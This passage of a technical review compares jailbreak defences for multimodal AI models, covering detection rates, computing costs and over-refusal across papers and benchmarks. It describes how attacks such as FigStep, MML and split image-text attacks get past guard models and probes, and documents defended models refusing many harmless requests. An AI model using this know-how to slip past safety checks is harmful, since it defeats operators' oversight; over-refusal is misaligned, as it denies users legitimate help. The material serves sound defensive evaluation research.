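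A copy of the model with a small trained adapter calculates L, while the original model writes the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on about 1,000 examples to widen the gap in L between harmful and harmless text. SafeProbing needs access to token probabilities.

The timing of the check mattered a lot on Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three text-only jailbreaks, the undefended model gave safe answers 18% of the time. A single SafeProbing check at the end raised this to 41%, checks at 5% of the steps raised it to 89%, and checks at 20% of the steps raised it to 93%. On Mistral-7B, a single check at the end was enough to get safe answers 85% of the time.

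Harmful answers often end with harmless text. In one of the paper's examples, L was 0.07 in the middle of a harmful guide but 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from the crime. SafeProbing measures what is likely to come next, so the latest sentences affect it strongly. A check that assesses the whole answer should be less affected by a harmless ending. SelfEval, which has the model review its finished answer, still did worse than SafeProbing. Over seven jailbreaks, it led to safe outcomes for 80% of attacks on Qwen and 94% on Mistral, compared with 95% and 98% for SafeProbing.

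More checks also give a harmless answer more chances to fall below the threshold. Of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, SafeProbing refused 18 on Qwen and 11 on Mistral.

There is less evidence for images. Zhao and colleagues calculated L for three multimodal models without the trained adapter, but did not report how many attacks the full defence would block. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average L was clearly lower on MM-SafetyBench attacks (1.7) than on harmless inputs (3.7). But more than a tenth of those attacks scored above 2.5, so the threshold of 2.0 from the text experiments would miss them. An operator would have to set a new threshold for each multimodal model.

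A system that checks its answer during generation still needs to hold some text back. If it checks at 20% of the steps, the checks are about five tokens apart on average, so a service that displays each token immediately could show the start of a harmful passage before the next check. A short buffer would reduce this risk with much less delay than waiting for the whole answer.

### Agentic Moderation: checks before and after

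Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Agentic Moderation*, combine an input check with a review of the draft. A coordinator passes each request between four components, which they call agents:

- The Shield screens the request against 45 policy categories, using the method of SHIELD, the same researchers' earlier defence, and passes on guidance for the answer.
- The Responder, which is the target model, writes an answer using that guidance.
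- The Evaluator labels the result as a refusal, a completed answer or a failure to follow the request, and rates completed answers for quality.
- The Reflector looks for safety problems in the draft. If it finds one, it writes a short description of the problem and a correction, and the Responder tries again.

Ren and colleagues tested the Shield and the Reflector alone and together on 100 requests sampled from each of five attack sets. They did not measure the Evaluator's effect separately. The table gives attack success and refusal rates in per cent.

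| Target model | ASR, no defence | ASR, Shield | ASR, Reflector | ASR, both | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 54 | 55 | 53 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71 | 66 | 65 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63 | 64 | 62 | 63 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6 | 26 | 26 | 23 | 21 | 38 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack success rate fell by 7% to 19%, but the improvement is clear only for the two LLaVA models. Using both agents was barely better than using one. Refusals of harmful requests rose on every model, by 8 to 17 points.

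The defence made harmful answers almost four times as common on Llama. Without it, 73% of Llama's answers neither refused nor followed the request. With both agents, that share fell by 34 percentage points, while refusals and harmful answers each rose by half that amount. The guidance seems to have helped the model understand requests, including harmful ones. The undefended model had been safe partly because it failed at the task, as with the split attacks in MME-Safety.

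### Block, rewrite, answer from text or redirect

Once a check has flagged a draft, the best response depends on what went wrong. If the request itself is harmful, blocking is safest because the user receives nothing based on the draft, whereas a rewriter works from the harmful draft and may keep part of it. But if the flag is a false alarm, blocking is the worst response because it withholds a harmless answer.

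When the check flags a harmless answer by mistake, answering from a caption works better than refusing. When Gou and colleagues replaced ECSO's last two steps with a fixed refusal, LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 30.6 to 30.0. The drop was small because the model flagged only about one of the 218 questions, and it would grow with more false alarms. Answering from a caption also suits harmful requests that the model would refuse in text. It does not suit questions that depend on fine visual detail or topics on which the language model has weak safety training.

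Rewriting suits cases where the request is reasonable but the draft answer is partly unsafe. Suppose the draft for the drain cleaner customer gives the right waiting time but suggests adding a second cleaner. A rewriter can remove that suggestion and keep the rest. It could also add a missing disclaimer to medical or financial advice, which MM-SafetyBench counts as unsafe without one.

Redirection works best when a request has a plausible harmless purpose. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a user asked for tools to fake business transactions, and after the Reflector's correction, the target model gave advice on testing payment software with made-up data. That advice would help a software tester and is less useful to a fraudster than the original answer. But the target model still writes the new answer, and the results for Llama show that guidance can make harmful answers more likely.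 A redirected answer therefore needs its own check before the user sees it.

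## How much time and computing do these defences add?

A defence can add very little computing and still make users wait much longer. If a system holds back an answer that takes 10 seconds to generate, then checks it for half a second, the overhead is only 5%, but the user waits 10.5 seconds for the first word. SmoothGuard uses about ten times the computing power because it generates ten answers per request, but the user waits little longer if the operator has enough idle hardware to generate them all at once.

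### Where the costs come from

A longer prompt usually adds the least time and computing. A model reads its input in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, so a hundred extra input tokens take much less time than a hundred extra output tokens. Operators who use an API still pay for every input token. Those who run the model themselves can put a fixed prompt at the start of the input and reuse the model's calculations for it across requests. Reuse is harder with AdaShield-A, whose prompt changes from one request to the next, and it doesn't work for a prompt that comes after the user's image.

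Each extra model call adds time and computing, but some calls add more than others. RapGuard and ECSO make two or four calls per request, and SIA makes three. Writing a second full answer can double the total time, while a yes-or-no verdict takes only a few tokens to write, although the model still has to reread the image and the draft.

A guard model also takes up memory, even when it has nothing to check. Each weight commonly takes two bytes, so Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion weights, needs about 24 GB. MLLM-Protector's detector and detoxifier together need about 20 GB, more than the 14 GB for a target model with 7 billion weights. Memory that holds a guard model can't hold the intermediate values of requests in progress, so the server may handle fewer requests at once. This lowers its throughput (the work it completes per second), even if a single request on an otherwise idle server takes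 no longer.

Some defences also take time to prepare before use. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 hours of training for MLLM-Protector. Its own defence uses a small probe to favour safer tokens during decoding, and fitting the probe took 0.03 hours, or just under two minutes. AdaShield-A trains no model, but it needs a pool of defence prompts. If each of its 156 training queries for QR produces one working prompt, testing every prompt on the 76 validation queries requires 11,856 answers. At 2 seconds each, one after another, that takes about six and a half hours, not counting the refinement itself or GPT-4's rephrasing.

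For an operator with many users, preparation adds little time per request: six and a half hours spread over a million requests is about 0.02 seconds each. Preparation matters more to an operator who often changes models. SafeSteer's probe uses the internal states of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. MLLM-Protector's detector and detoxifier take only text as input, so an operator can keep them when the target model changes.

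### The expected cost of a staged pipeline

Most pipelines don't run every stage on every request, so adding up the costs of all the stages gives too high a figure. For a pipeline with an input check, a target model, a draft check and a repair step, the expected cost per request is

expected cost = D + (1 − s) × (T + V + r × R)

D is the time the input check takes, T is the time the target model takes to draft an answer, V is the time it takes to check the draft, and R is the time it takes to rewrite or regenerate a flagged draft. All four can instead be measured in money or arithmetic operations, as long as they use the same unit. The input check stops a share s of requests with a fixed refusal, and the draft check flags a share r of drafts.

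Suppose the hardware shop's assistant takes 2 seconds to answer. Its input check takes 0.1 seconds and stops 2% of requests. The draft check takes 0.3 seconds and flags 5% of drafts, and a repair takes 2.5 seconds:

expected cost = 0.1 + 0.98 × (2 + 0.3 + 0.05 × 2.5) = 2.48 seconds

The defence adds 0.48 seconds, an overhead of 24%. The draft check accounts for 0.29 seconds of this because almost every request goes through it. Repairs account for only 0.12 seconds, although each one takes more than eight times as long as a check. Speeding up the draft check would therefore save more time than speeding up repairs.

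The average does not show the large difference in waiting time between users. A customer whose draft passes waits 2.4 seconds, while one whose draft is flagged, usually wrongly, waits 4.9 seconds.

An input check can itself have two stages, with a cheap check for every request and an expensive one for the suspicious cases:

D = c₁ + q × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute used per request by the first and second checks, and q is the share of requests that the first check passes on to the second. If the first check uses a third as much compute as the second, the two-stage design uses less compute than running the second check on every request as long as q is below two-thirds.

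### Running a check in parallel

A check that needs only the request can run while the target model is already working on its answer. The server holds back the answer until the check has finished, and discards it if the check flags the request. For a request that passes, the time until the answer is complete changes as follows:

time in sequence = D + T

time in parallel = the longer of D and T

Suppose the check takes 0.5 seconds, and the target model produces its first word after 0.3 seconds and finishes after 2. If the model starts only once the check is done, the user sees the first word after 0.8 seconds and the complete answer after 2.5. If both start together and the output is held until the check is done, the first word appears after 0.5 seconds and the answer is complete after 2, as it would be without the defence.

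Running the check and the answering model at the same time wastes some work on answers that the check then blocks. If the check stops 2% of requests and the server cancels those answers immediately, average processing time rises only from 2.46 to 2.47 seconds per request. During a wave of attacks in which the check stops half of all requests, it rises from 1.5 to 1.75 seconds. The gain in speed also depends on the two models not competing for the same processor.

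Many defences can't work this way. AdaShield-A has to choose its prompt before the target model starts, and a draft check needs a draft.

### What Anthropic's text classifiers cost

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains guard models called constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules. The published tests concern text, but they are a useful reference point for multimodal defences. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* announcement reports that the first version required 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model. Its *next generation constitutional classifiers* announcement puts the increase for the successor at about 1%.

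*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing its system needed, although the first change increased it. The earlier version checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got around it with answers that looked harmless without the request. The new classifier read both together, which took about 50% more computing than the earlier system.

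They then put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost of the main one. It passed on roughly 10% of traffic. With the main classifier's cost set to 1, the formula gives

D = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier before it, but a newer, more efficient main classifier alone gave a threefold reduction. Much of the reduction therefore came from better engineering rather than the two-stage design.

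In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. The probe reads internal states that the target model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-weight version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

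On real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of requests on to the next stage. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives a compute figure of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The final version's 3.5% in the comparison table is a percentage of the earlier system's compute, not the unguarded model's. If the earlier system added 23.7% to the unguarded model's compute, the final version adds about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic announced.

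Most operators of multimodal models shouldn't expect an overhead as low as 1%. Those who reach their model through an API can't use the probe. These classifiers also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. With a broader policy, a guard's first stage would probably send more requests to the second.

The relative increase in computing from a guard also depends on the size of the target model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reading a token takes about two operations per weight. By that estimate, a guard with 12 billion weights needs about 1.7 times as much computing to read a request as a target model with 7 billion. The same guard would add very little to the computing of a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

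### Short refusals save time

Wang and colleagues timed AdaShield on LLaVA with 50 harmless and 50 harmful queries. The table shows their average times and what these imply for traffic in which 1% or 50% of requests are harmful.

| Defence | Harmless, seconds | Harmful, seconds | Average at 1% harmful, seconds | Change at 1% harmful | Change at 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 9.40 | 1.84 | | |
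| FigStep's defence prompt | 1.86 | 6.78 | 1.91 | +4% | −23% |
| AdaShield-S (static prompt) | 2.78 | 2.02 | 2.77 | +51% | −57% |
| AdaShield-A (retrieved prompt) | 1.82 | 1.46 | 1.82 | −1% | −71% |
| MLLM-Protector | 2.88 | 16.03 | 3.01 | +64% | +69% |

Both versions of AdaShield make the model much faster on harmful queries because it replies "I am sorry" in a few tokens, while the undefended model often complies and writes a long answer. MLLM-Protector slows responses to these queries because the target model first writes the long answer and the detoxifier then writes another. An input detector that sends a fixed refusal would save even more time than AdaShield, since the target model wouldn't have to run at all.

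This saving counts for little when attacks are rare. At 1% harmful traffic, the averages for the undefended model and the static prompt are

undefended = 0.99 × 1.76 + 0.01 × 9.40 = 1.84 seconds

static prompt = 0.99 × 2.78 + 0.01 × 2.02 = 2.77 seconds

The static prompt therefore adds about 51% to the average time per query, although it would cut that average by more than half on a test split equally between harmful and harmless queries. It saves time overall only if more than about 12% of requests are harmful. The retrieved prompt breaks even when about 0.75% are harmful, so it adds no time at 1%. Either prompt saves little time if the undefended model already refuses most attacks.

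AdaShield-S, the static prompt, adds a second to harmless queries, while FigStep's older 40-word defence prompt adds 0.1 seconds. AdaShield-S has fewer than 70 words, so reading time can hardly explain the difference. The prompt probably makes the model write longer answers, perhaps because the model comments on the safety checks before answering. AdaShield-A mostly avoids this delay by adding no prompt to unfamiliar requests.

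These timings are too rough to show small differences reliably. AdaShield-A's extra 0.06 seconds per harmless query adds up to 3 seconds over all 50 queries, which a single longer answer could explain. Wang and colleagues also don't report hardware or answer lengths with the timings.

### More recent measurements

Zhang and colleagues measured their demonstration-inserting defence on five models. On Qwen3-VL, the overhead fell with model size, from 17.6% at 2 billion weights to 13.4% at 8 billion and 9.4% at 30 billion. On Kimi-VL-A3B it was 10.9%. They attribute the trend to the detector, whose running time stays nearly constant while larger models take longer to write their answers.

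That explains why the percentage falls, but the defence also added more time on larger models, with 0.13 seconds on the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 0.27 on the largest. A detector that takes the same time on every model can't account for that increase. The rest of the added time probably comes from the five inserted demonstrations, which a larger model takes longer to process. If so, the overhead on ordinary traffic should be lower than these figures wherever the detector lets most requests through unchanged.

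Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, measured how much time four defences added to an undefended baseline of 2.35 seconds per query. Their own defence, RAI, added 13.2%. It strengthens signs of danger in the image vectors once, before the language model processes them. AdaShield added 21.7%. ShiftDC, which corrects the model's internal states, added 54.0%, and CoCA, which adjusts the token scores, added 117.9%. The researchers attribute RAI's smaller delay to acting once instead of repeatedly during decoding.

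RAI's 13.2% overhead, or 0.31 seconds, is surprisingly high because comparing a set of image vectors with a short list of risk words is a tiny calculation for a modern graphics processor. Inefficient code or longer answers may explain most of the extra time. If so, a better implementation could reduce the overhead considerably.

SafeProbing's overhead depends on how often it checks the unfinished answer. Zhao and colleagues timed it on a text-only Qwen model with harmless instructions. Answers took 1.12 times as long as undefended ones with checks at 5% of the decoding steps, and 1.48 times as long with checks at 20%. Each additional 5% of steps checked added about 0.65 seconds to an undefended time of roughly 5.3 seconds.

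Raising the share checked from 5% to 20% quadrupled the added time but increased safe answers on Qwen by only about four percentage points. Zhao and colleagues describe SafeProbing as adding less overhead than existing detection methods. This is true at 5%, but at the 20% used in their main experiments, it was slower than SelfEval, which took 1.30 times as long as no defence. The other two methods were much slower. Backtranslation, which has the model guess the request from its answer, took 2.19 times as long as no defence, and RobustAligned, which tests many shortened copies of the request, took 8.18 times as long.

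Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL produced 98 tokens per second without a defence, 93 with SafeSteer, 47 with MLLM-Protector and 29 with ECSO. Each token therefore took 3.4 times as long with ECSO. A short yes-or-no verdict should add far less time than that, so the model probably went through the captioning and second answer for many requests. ECSO also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 16.1, which suggests that Qwen2.5-VL flagged many of its harmless drafts. A model that flags few drafts might slow down much less with ECSO.

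The largest reported slowdowns come from running a model on several copies of each image. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, 2026), an audit of simplified versions of several defences, reports that using five noisy copies took 5.45 to 12.76 times as long as running the model without a defence. With two safety prompts added, the range was 4.36 to 16.59 times. Five copies should take about five times as long, so the higher ratios must include other delays, such as creating and saving the copies or using the hardware less efficiently.

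These ratios describe the time to process a whole batch of requests, and Nutfullin and colleagues warn against reading them as the delay for a single request. A server with enough spare capacity could process the five copies at once, so the user would wait only for the slowest one. But a busy server would need at least five times the hardware to serve the same number of users.

### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

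The same defence can get very different overhead figures in different papers, so RAI's 13.2%, SafeProbing's 12% and the static AdaShield prompt's 51% do not reliably rank the three. AdaShield added 21.7% in the RAI comparison, but the earlier LLaVA timings imply anything from a large increase to a large saving. MLLM-Protector added 64% on LLaVA when 1% of traffic was harmful, but more than doubled the time per token on Qwen2.5-VL.

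The mix of harmful and harmless requests can produce such gaps on its own. If roughly 6% of requests were harmful, the static prompt would add about 22% based on the LLaVA timings, the same as AdaShield in the RAI comparison. The RAI table doesn't give the request mix behind its averages or name the target model, so readers can't adjust its figures to another service's traffic.

Answer length also affects how much a check adds in percentage terms. A check that takes 0.3 seconds adds 30% to a one-second answer and 3% to a ten-second answer. Zeng and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, and Nutfullin and colleagues capped them at 256. A low cap makes any fixed delay look larger than it would in a service that writes long answers. Measuring tokens per second misses the time saved when a defence replaces a long answer with a short refusal.

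The added time also depends on hardware and batching. Wang, Chen and colleagues used RTX A6000 Ada processors, Zeng and colleagues used a single A800, and the batch ratios come from B200 and H100 processors. A processor that handles one request at a time often has spare capacity, so a small detector may add almost no delay. When the processor is full, every extra operation takes capacity from other requests. An overhead measured on an otherwise idle machine can therefore be much lower than the overhead in a busy service.

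A fair comparison would need every defence to be tested on the same hardware and target model, with the batch size, number of simultaneous requests and maximum answer length stated. It would also need separate times and answer lengths for harmless requests that pass, harmless requests wrongly flagged, attacks stopped and attacks missed. Operators could then calculate the average time for their own traffic from the share of each kind of request.

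A full report would also give the delay before the first word, the total time, and the time that the slowest 5% of users exceed, since the users who trigger a repair may barely affect the average. To help estimate the operator's bill, it would include the peak memory, the number of requests the server can complete per second at full load, and the one-off preparation time. For defences that call an outside service, as DefenSee does with GPT-4o, it would also need to include the price of those calls and the time spent waiting for them.

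## How well do they stop known attacks, and how often do they refuse harmless requests?

Most papers that introduce a defence compare it with a few others that the same researchers chose and set up. OmniSafeBench-MM, by Jia and colleagues, is a broader comparison of 13 defences on one target model, GPT-4o, against four attack sets (CS-DJ, FigStep, MML and HIMRD). All 13 defences work outside the model. Jia also helped to develop JailGuard, one of the 13, so the researchers are not entirely neutral, but JailGuard does not perform especially well.

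### Thirteen defences on GPT-4o

Jia and colleagues give each answer three scores. H measures how severe the harm could be, from 1 to 10. A measures how fully the answer does what the request asked, and D measures how much usable detail it contains, both from 1 to 5. An attack counts as successful if

H ≥ 3 and A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3

An answer that scores 6 for harm and 4 for following the request, but only 2 for detail, therefore counts as a failed attack. This rule is stricter than keyword scoring, so the rates look low compared with those in many other papers. A defence can also lower its ASR under this rule by making harmful answers vaguer, without causing more refusals.

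The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, for seven of the defences. QGuard is a guard model that uses questions about the request to screen it and needs no training.

| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 |
| JailGuard | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 |
| ECSO | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 |
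| Llama Guard 4 | 21.60 | 9.40 | 55.67 | 1.27 |
| QGuard | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| ShieldLM | 21.07 | 9.07 | 56.27 | 7.20 |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 | 3.73 |

No defence works best against every attack. QGuard has the lowest attack success rate on MML and HIMRD, AdaShield-S on FigStep, and JailGuard on CS-DJ. Doing well against one attack doesn't guarantee doing well against another. JailGuard blocks almost no MML attacks, while QGuard stops nearly all of them but fewer than a fifth of the CS-DJ attacks that would otherwise succeed.

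QGuard cuts the average attack success rate across the four sets from 25.5% to 5.6%, and MLLM-Protector cuts it to 5.9%. AdaShield-S comes third at 12.4%. These averages depend heavily on MML, which accounts for more than half of the total without a defence and which an operator's attackers may never use.

JailGuard, CIDER and UniGuard are the three defences that bring ASR on CS-DJ below 4%, and all of them alter or clean the image. On FigStep, JailGuard and CIDER lower ASR by only about half a percentage point, which fits the earlier finding that legible writing survives such changes.

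Llama Guard 4 added very little to GPT-4o's own resistance to FigStep. If each set contained 1,500 attacks, which fits the reported percentages, 145 succeeded without a defence and 141 with Llama Guard 4 in place. The guard may also have flagged many of the other 1,355 attacks, but GPT-4o already resisted those without it, so the result doesn't show how many FigStep attacks the guard recognises.

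Jia and colleagues write that ShieldLM and Llama Guard 3 have consistently low ASRs of about 8% to 21%, but in their table ShieldLM's ASR on MML is 56.27%, a third of a percentage point below the undefended rate. Their text and table also differ slightly on a fine-tuned LLaVA, whose ASR on MML rises from 0.93% to 1.73% in the text and from 0.67% to 1.13% in the table. The table seems more reliable, at least for ShieldLM, because it gives a separate figure for each attack.

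A larger gap is that the defence comparison includes no harmless requests. QGuard's 0.13% on MML could mean that it detects harmful content in that format, or that it rejects the format whatever the content. MLLM-Protector's 0.27% is ambiguous in the same way, especially as its detector also flags some harmless answers. MiniGPT-v2 reached 0% by refusing nearly everything.

### Guard models that recognise the format

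*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem directly by having 18 models classify requests as safe or unsafe. Some were dedicated guard models and others were general models that accept text, images and sound. The benchmark covers 22 kinds of jailbreak, including FigStep and MML.

One of the harmless tests takes stock sentences from jailbreak datasets, such as a request to list the steps of the activity in the picture, and pairs them at random with ordinary images. The sentences, the images and their combinations are all harmless, so a guard that flags a pair must be reacting to the sentence. The table compares false positive rates, in percent, on these pairs and on ordinary questions about images.

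| Guard | FigStep caught | MML caught | Ordinary questions flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100 | 100 | 0 | 84 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95 | 67 | 21 | 74 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 93 | 2 | 37 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90 | 95 | 1 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 78 | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned as a guard | 97 | 63 | 0 | 47 |

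The researchers' own rebuild of MultiGuard caught every FigStep and MML attack and flagged no ordinary image questions, but it flagged 84% of the harmless look-alikes. Those false alarms would not have shown up in a study that used only attacks and ordinary questions. The rebuilt version also flagged 79% of inputs from two attack sets after the researchers replaced the images with blank ones. Much of its perfect detection probably comes from recognising how an attack is phrased.

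The 84% figure is mainly a warning that the detection rates may not carry over to attacks with other wording. It is not an estimate of how often MultiGuard would refuse customers, because few real users will send a holiday photograph with a sentence copied from a jailbreak.

Fine-tuning involved the same trade-off. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on about 9,400 safe and unsafe examples, it flagged far more MML attacks but also nearly twice as many harmless look-alikes. Some of the training examples came from MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, so the stock sentences would have been familiar to the model.

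OmniGuard-7B, by contrast, almost never flags a harmless look-alike, but it misses 91% of MML attacks. MiMo-V2.5, a general model with no special training as a guard, had the best overall balance. With 311 billion weights, it would be expensive to run on every request.

All the guards had difficulty with the split attacks in SIUO. The 15 models in the main comparison caught an average of 39% of these cases, and OmniGuard-7B caught 8%.

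### Harmless requests under a safety prompt

Some studies were designed to measure over-refusal. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) examined why simple defences brought attack success close to zero on the standard test sets even though multimodal models were easy to jailbreak. Part of their explanation is that the defended models refused far too many harmless requests.

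Two tests checked whether models defended by AdaShield-S or fine-tuned on a safety dataset called VLGuard refuse harmless requests. In one, the models received safe pictures and a request to describe them. In the other, they received MM-SafetyBench questions reworded to remove the harmful content, with either a blank picture or none. The defended models often refused in both tests. The description test is more convincing, because some of the reworded questions make no sense without their picture, so a model may be right not to answer them.

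Guo and colleagues also found that the defences carried over well to attack sets they had not been built for. Researchers usually count this in a defence's favour. But a model that has become suspicious of everything will also do well on new attacks, so good transfer is hard to interpret without harmless requests from the same sources. (The measured rates have faults of their own: merely telling a model to add "I'm sorry" after its answer brought ASR on FigStep close to zero.)

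Guo and colleagues had Llama 3.1, a text-only model, check the typed request before LLaVA could answer. On VLGuard's paired safe and unsafe requests, this balanced safety and helpfulness better than a LLaVA fine-tuned on the same dataset. But the checker can miss attacks that depend on the image, which it can't process. On MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with writing, the 8-billion-parameter version failed to refuse 80% of attacks when given only the typed text and 47% when also given a caption. Adding a prompt that warned about harmful scenarios lowered the 47% only to 42%.

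Ordinary benchmarks can fail to show that a safety prompt makes a model refuse more harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that text-only models using either of two prompt-based defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, the defences raised refusal rates by 8 and 16 percentage points.

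The effect can be much larger on multimodal models. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) built a set of 1,167 attacks called ComicJailbreak and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same sensitive topic. They tested the defences AdaShield, Attack-as-Defense and self-reflection, in which the model reviews its answer and rewrites it if necessary.

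AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 80 percentage points on several models, including Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Without a defence, these models refused fewer than 10% of such requests. Self-reflection barely changed the refusal rate for harmless requests but was much less effective at stopping attacks. None of the three defences clearly improved the balance between stopping attacks and answering harmless requests in the strongest commercial models, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview remained the most vulnerable of all.

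Those refusal rates are less extreme than they look. Tan and colleagues combine the results for several versions of each request, and their figures suggest that one refused version is enough for the request to count as refused. If a request has six versions and the model refuses each independently with a probability of 25%, then

share of requests counted as refused = 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

A rise of 80 points could therefore come from a model that refuses about a quarter of individual requests. That would still be a serious problem for a service whose customers ask about medicines or solvents, but it is much less than refusing nearly everything.

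### Safety and helpfulness over several turns

AdaShield's adaptive version did much better on *MTMCS-Bench*, which uses conversations with three user turns. In the escalation set, the user starts with innocent questions about an image and reveals a harmful aim in the last turn. In the context-switch set, the user states the harmful aim first and then asks questions that would look innocent on their own. Each harmful conversation has a safe counterpart with the same image and most of the same questions.

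The target model was Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5-mini scored its answers from 1 to 5, for safety on the harmful conversations and for helpfulness on the safe ones. Self-Exam has the model check its own output, Immune changes decoding, and DPP and AdaShield-A add a defence prompt.

| Defence | Escalation, safety | Escalation, helpfulness | Context switch, safety | Context switch, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
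| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| AdaShield-A | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 |

AdaShield-A raised the safety score by about one point in both sets and lowered helpfulness by at most 0.1. DPP did slightly better on every measure. Immune improved safety in the context-switch set but lowered helpfulness by almost 0.9 points.

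AdaShield-A probably added its defence prompt to the safe conversations as well as the harmful ones. Each safe conversation shares an image and most of its text with a harmful twin, so AdaShield-A's similarity check should usually treat the two alike. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore appears to have stayed helpful with the defence prompt in place.

The prompts didn't make the model better at working out what users wanted, though. On *MTMCS-Bench*'s multiple-choice questions about the user's intention, accuracy for harmful context-switch conversations fell from 76% to 51% with AdaShield-A and to 54% with DPP. The model still became safer, which suggests that the prompts made it more cautious in general, as Long and colleagues found for other safety prompts.

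Differences in the harmless requests probably explain much of the gap between these results and ComicJailbreak's. The safe conversations in *MTMCS-Bench* concern everyday photographs and often openly aim to keep people safe, such as by asking what equipment hikers need near a cliff. ComicJailbreak's harmless requests cover sensitive topics and use the same format as the attacks. The two studies also measure different things, since a cautious answer that leaves out useful detail can lose half a point for helpfulness without being a refusal.

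### FlowGuard and its rivals

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, compared several defences with their own detector, FlowGuard. It obtains the target model's probabilities for the first token of an answer three times: from the text alone, from the image with a neutral request to describe it, and from the two together. One of its four measures is

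S = average entropy of the two separate predictions − entropy of the joint prediction

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. The model should be more certain when given a photograph of a cat and the question "What is this?" together than when given each separately, so S is positive. When an attack makes the combination harder to predict, S can turn negative. The other three measures compare the predictions with one another, and FlowGuard flags requests whose four values look unlike those of 10,000 harmless ones. Removing S hurt detection most on the attack sets.

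The table shows attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B for harmful requests from VLSafe. ArtPrompt attacks through the text, VAJM through small pixel changes, and CBSC through image and text together.

| Defence | No jailbreak | ArtPrompt | VAJM | CBSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 94.2 |
| CIDER | 34.5 | 49.5 | 12.8 | 25.8 |
| UniGuard | 16.8 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 82.9 |
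| ECSO | 12.1 | 53.1 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| FlowGuard | 3.8 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 9.2 |

ECSO works well against the pixel attack but is almost useless against the text attack, as expected, since it works by removing the image. Llama Guard 4 is best on the text attack and weaker when the attack uses both text and images. FlowGuard's performance varies least across the attacks, but its developers chose the comparison.

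Yeon and colleagues also measured accuracy on harmless requests and found that the defences struggled with different kinds. On MOSSBench, whose harmless requests look dangerous, accuracy fell from 82% to 65% with UniGuard, 75% with Llama Guard 4 and 80% with FlowGuard. Llama Guard 4 lost only half a point on ordinary picture questions. CIDER did worst on VizWiz, a set of often blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people, where accuracy fell from 56% to 35%. A service that used CIDER would therefore fail many blind people who need descriptions of their surroundings.

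Two quite different defences have been tested under the name UniGuard. Jia and colleagues describe it as a method that purifies the input, and in their tests it cut the success rate of the CS-DJ attack to 3.5%. Yeon and colleagues used a single written sentence telling the model not to include harmful content, so the poor results they got are weak evidence of how well the purifier works.

Llama Guard 4's results on FigStep are harder to reconcile. It barely changed the attack's success rate against GPT-4o in OmniSafeBench-MM, but Yeon and colleagues found that it cut the rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84% to 4% with requests from MM-SafetyBench. With requests from another dataset, VLSU, the rate fell from 85% to 23%, so the subject of the requests matters. Llama Guard 4 checks for a fixed list of hazards, which may not include all 50 kinds of harm that OmniSafeBench-MM covers. The target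 model may matter too. The few FigStep attacks that get past GPT-4o could be those whose harm is least obvious, which a guard would probably also miss.

### Newer models without an added defence

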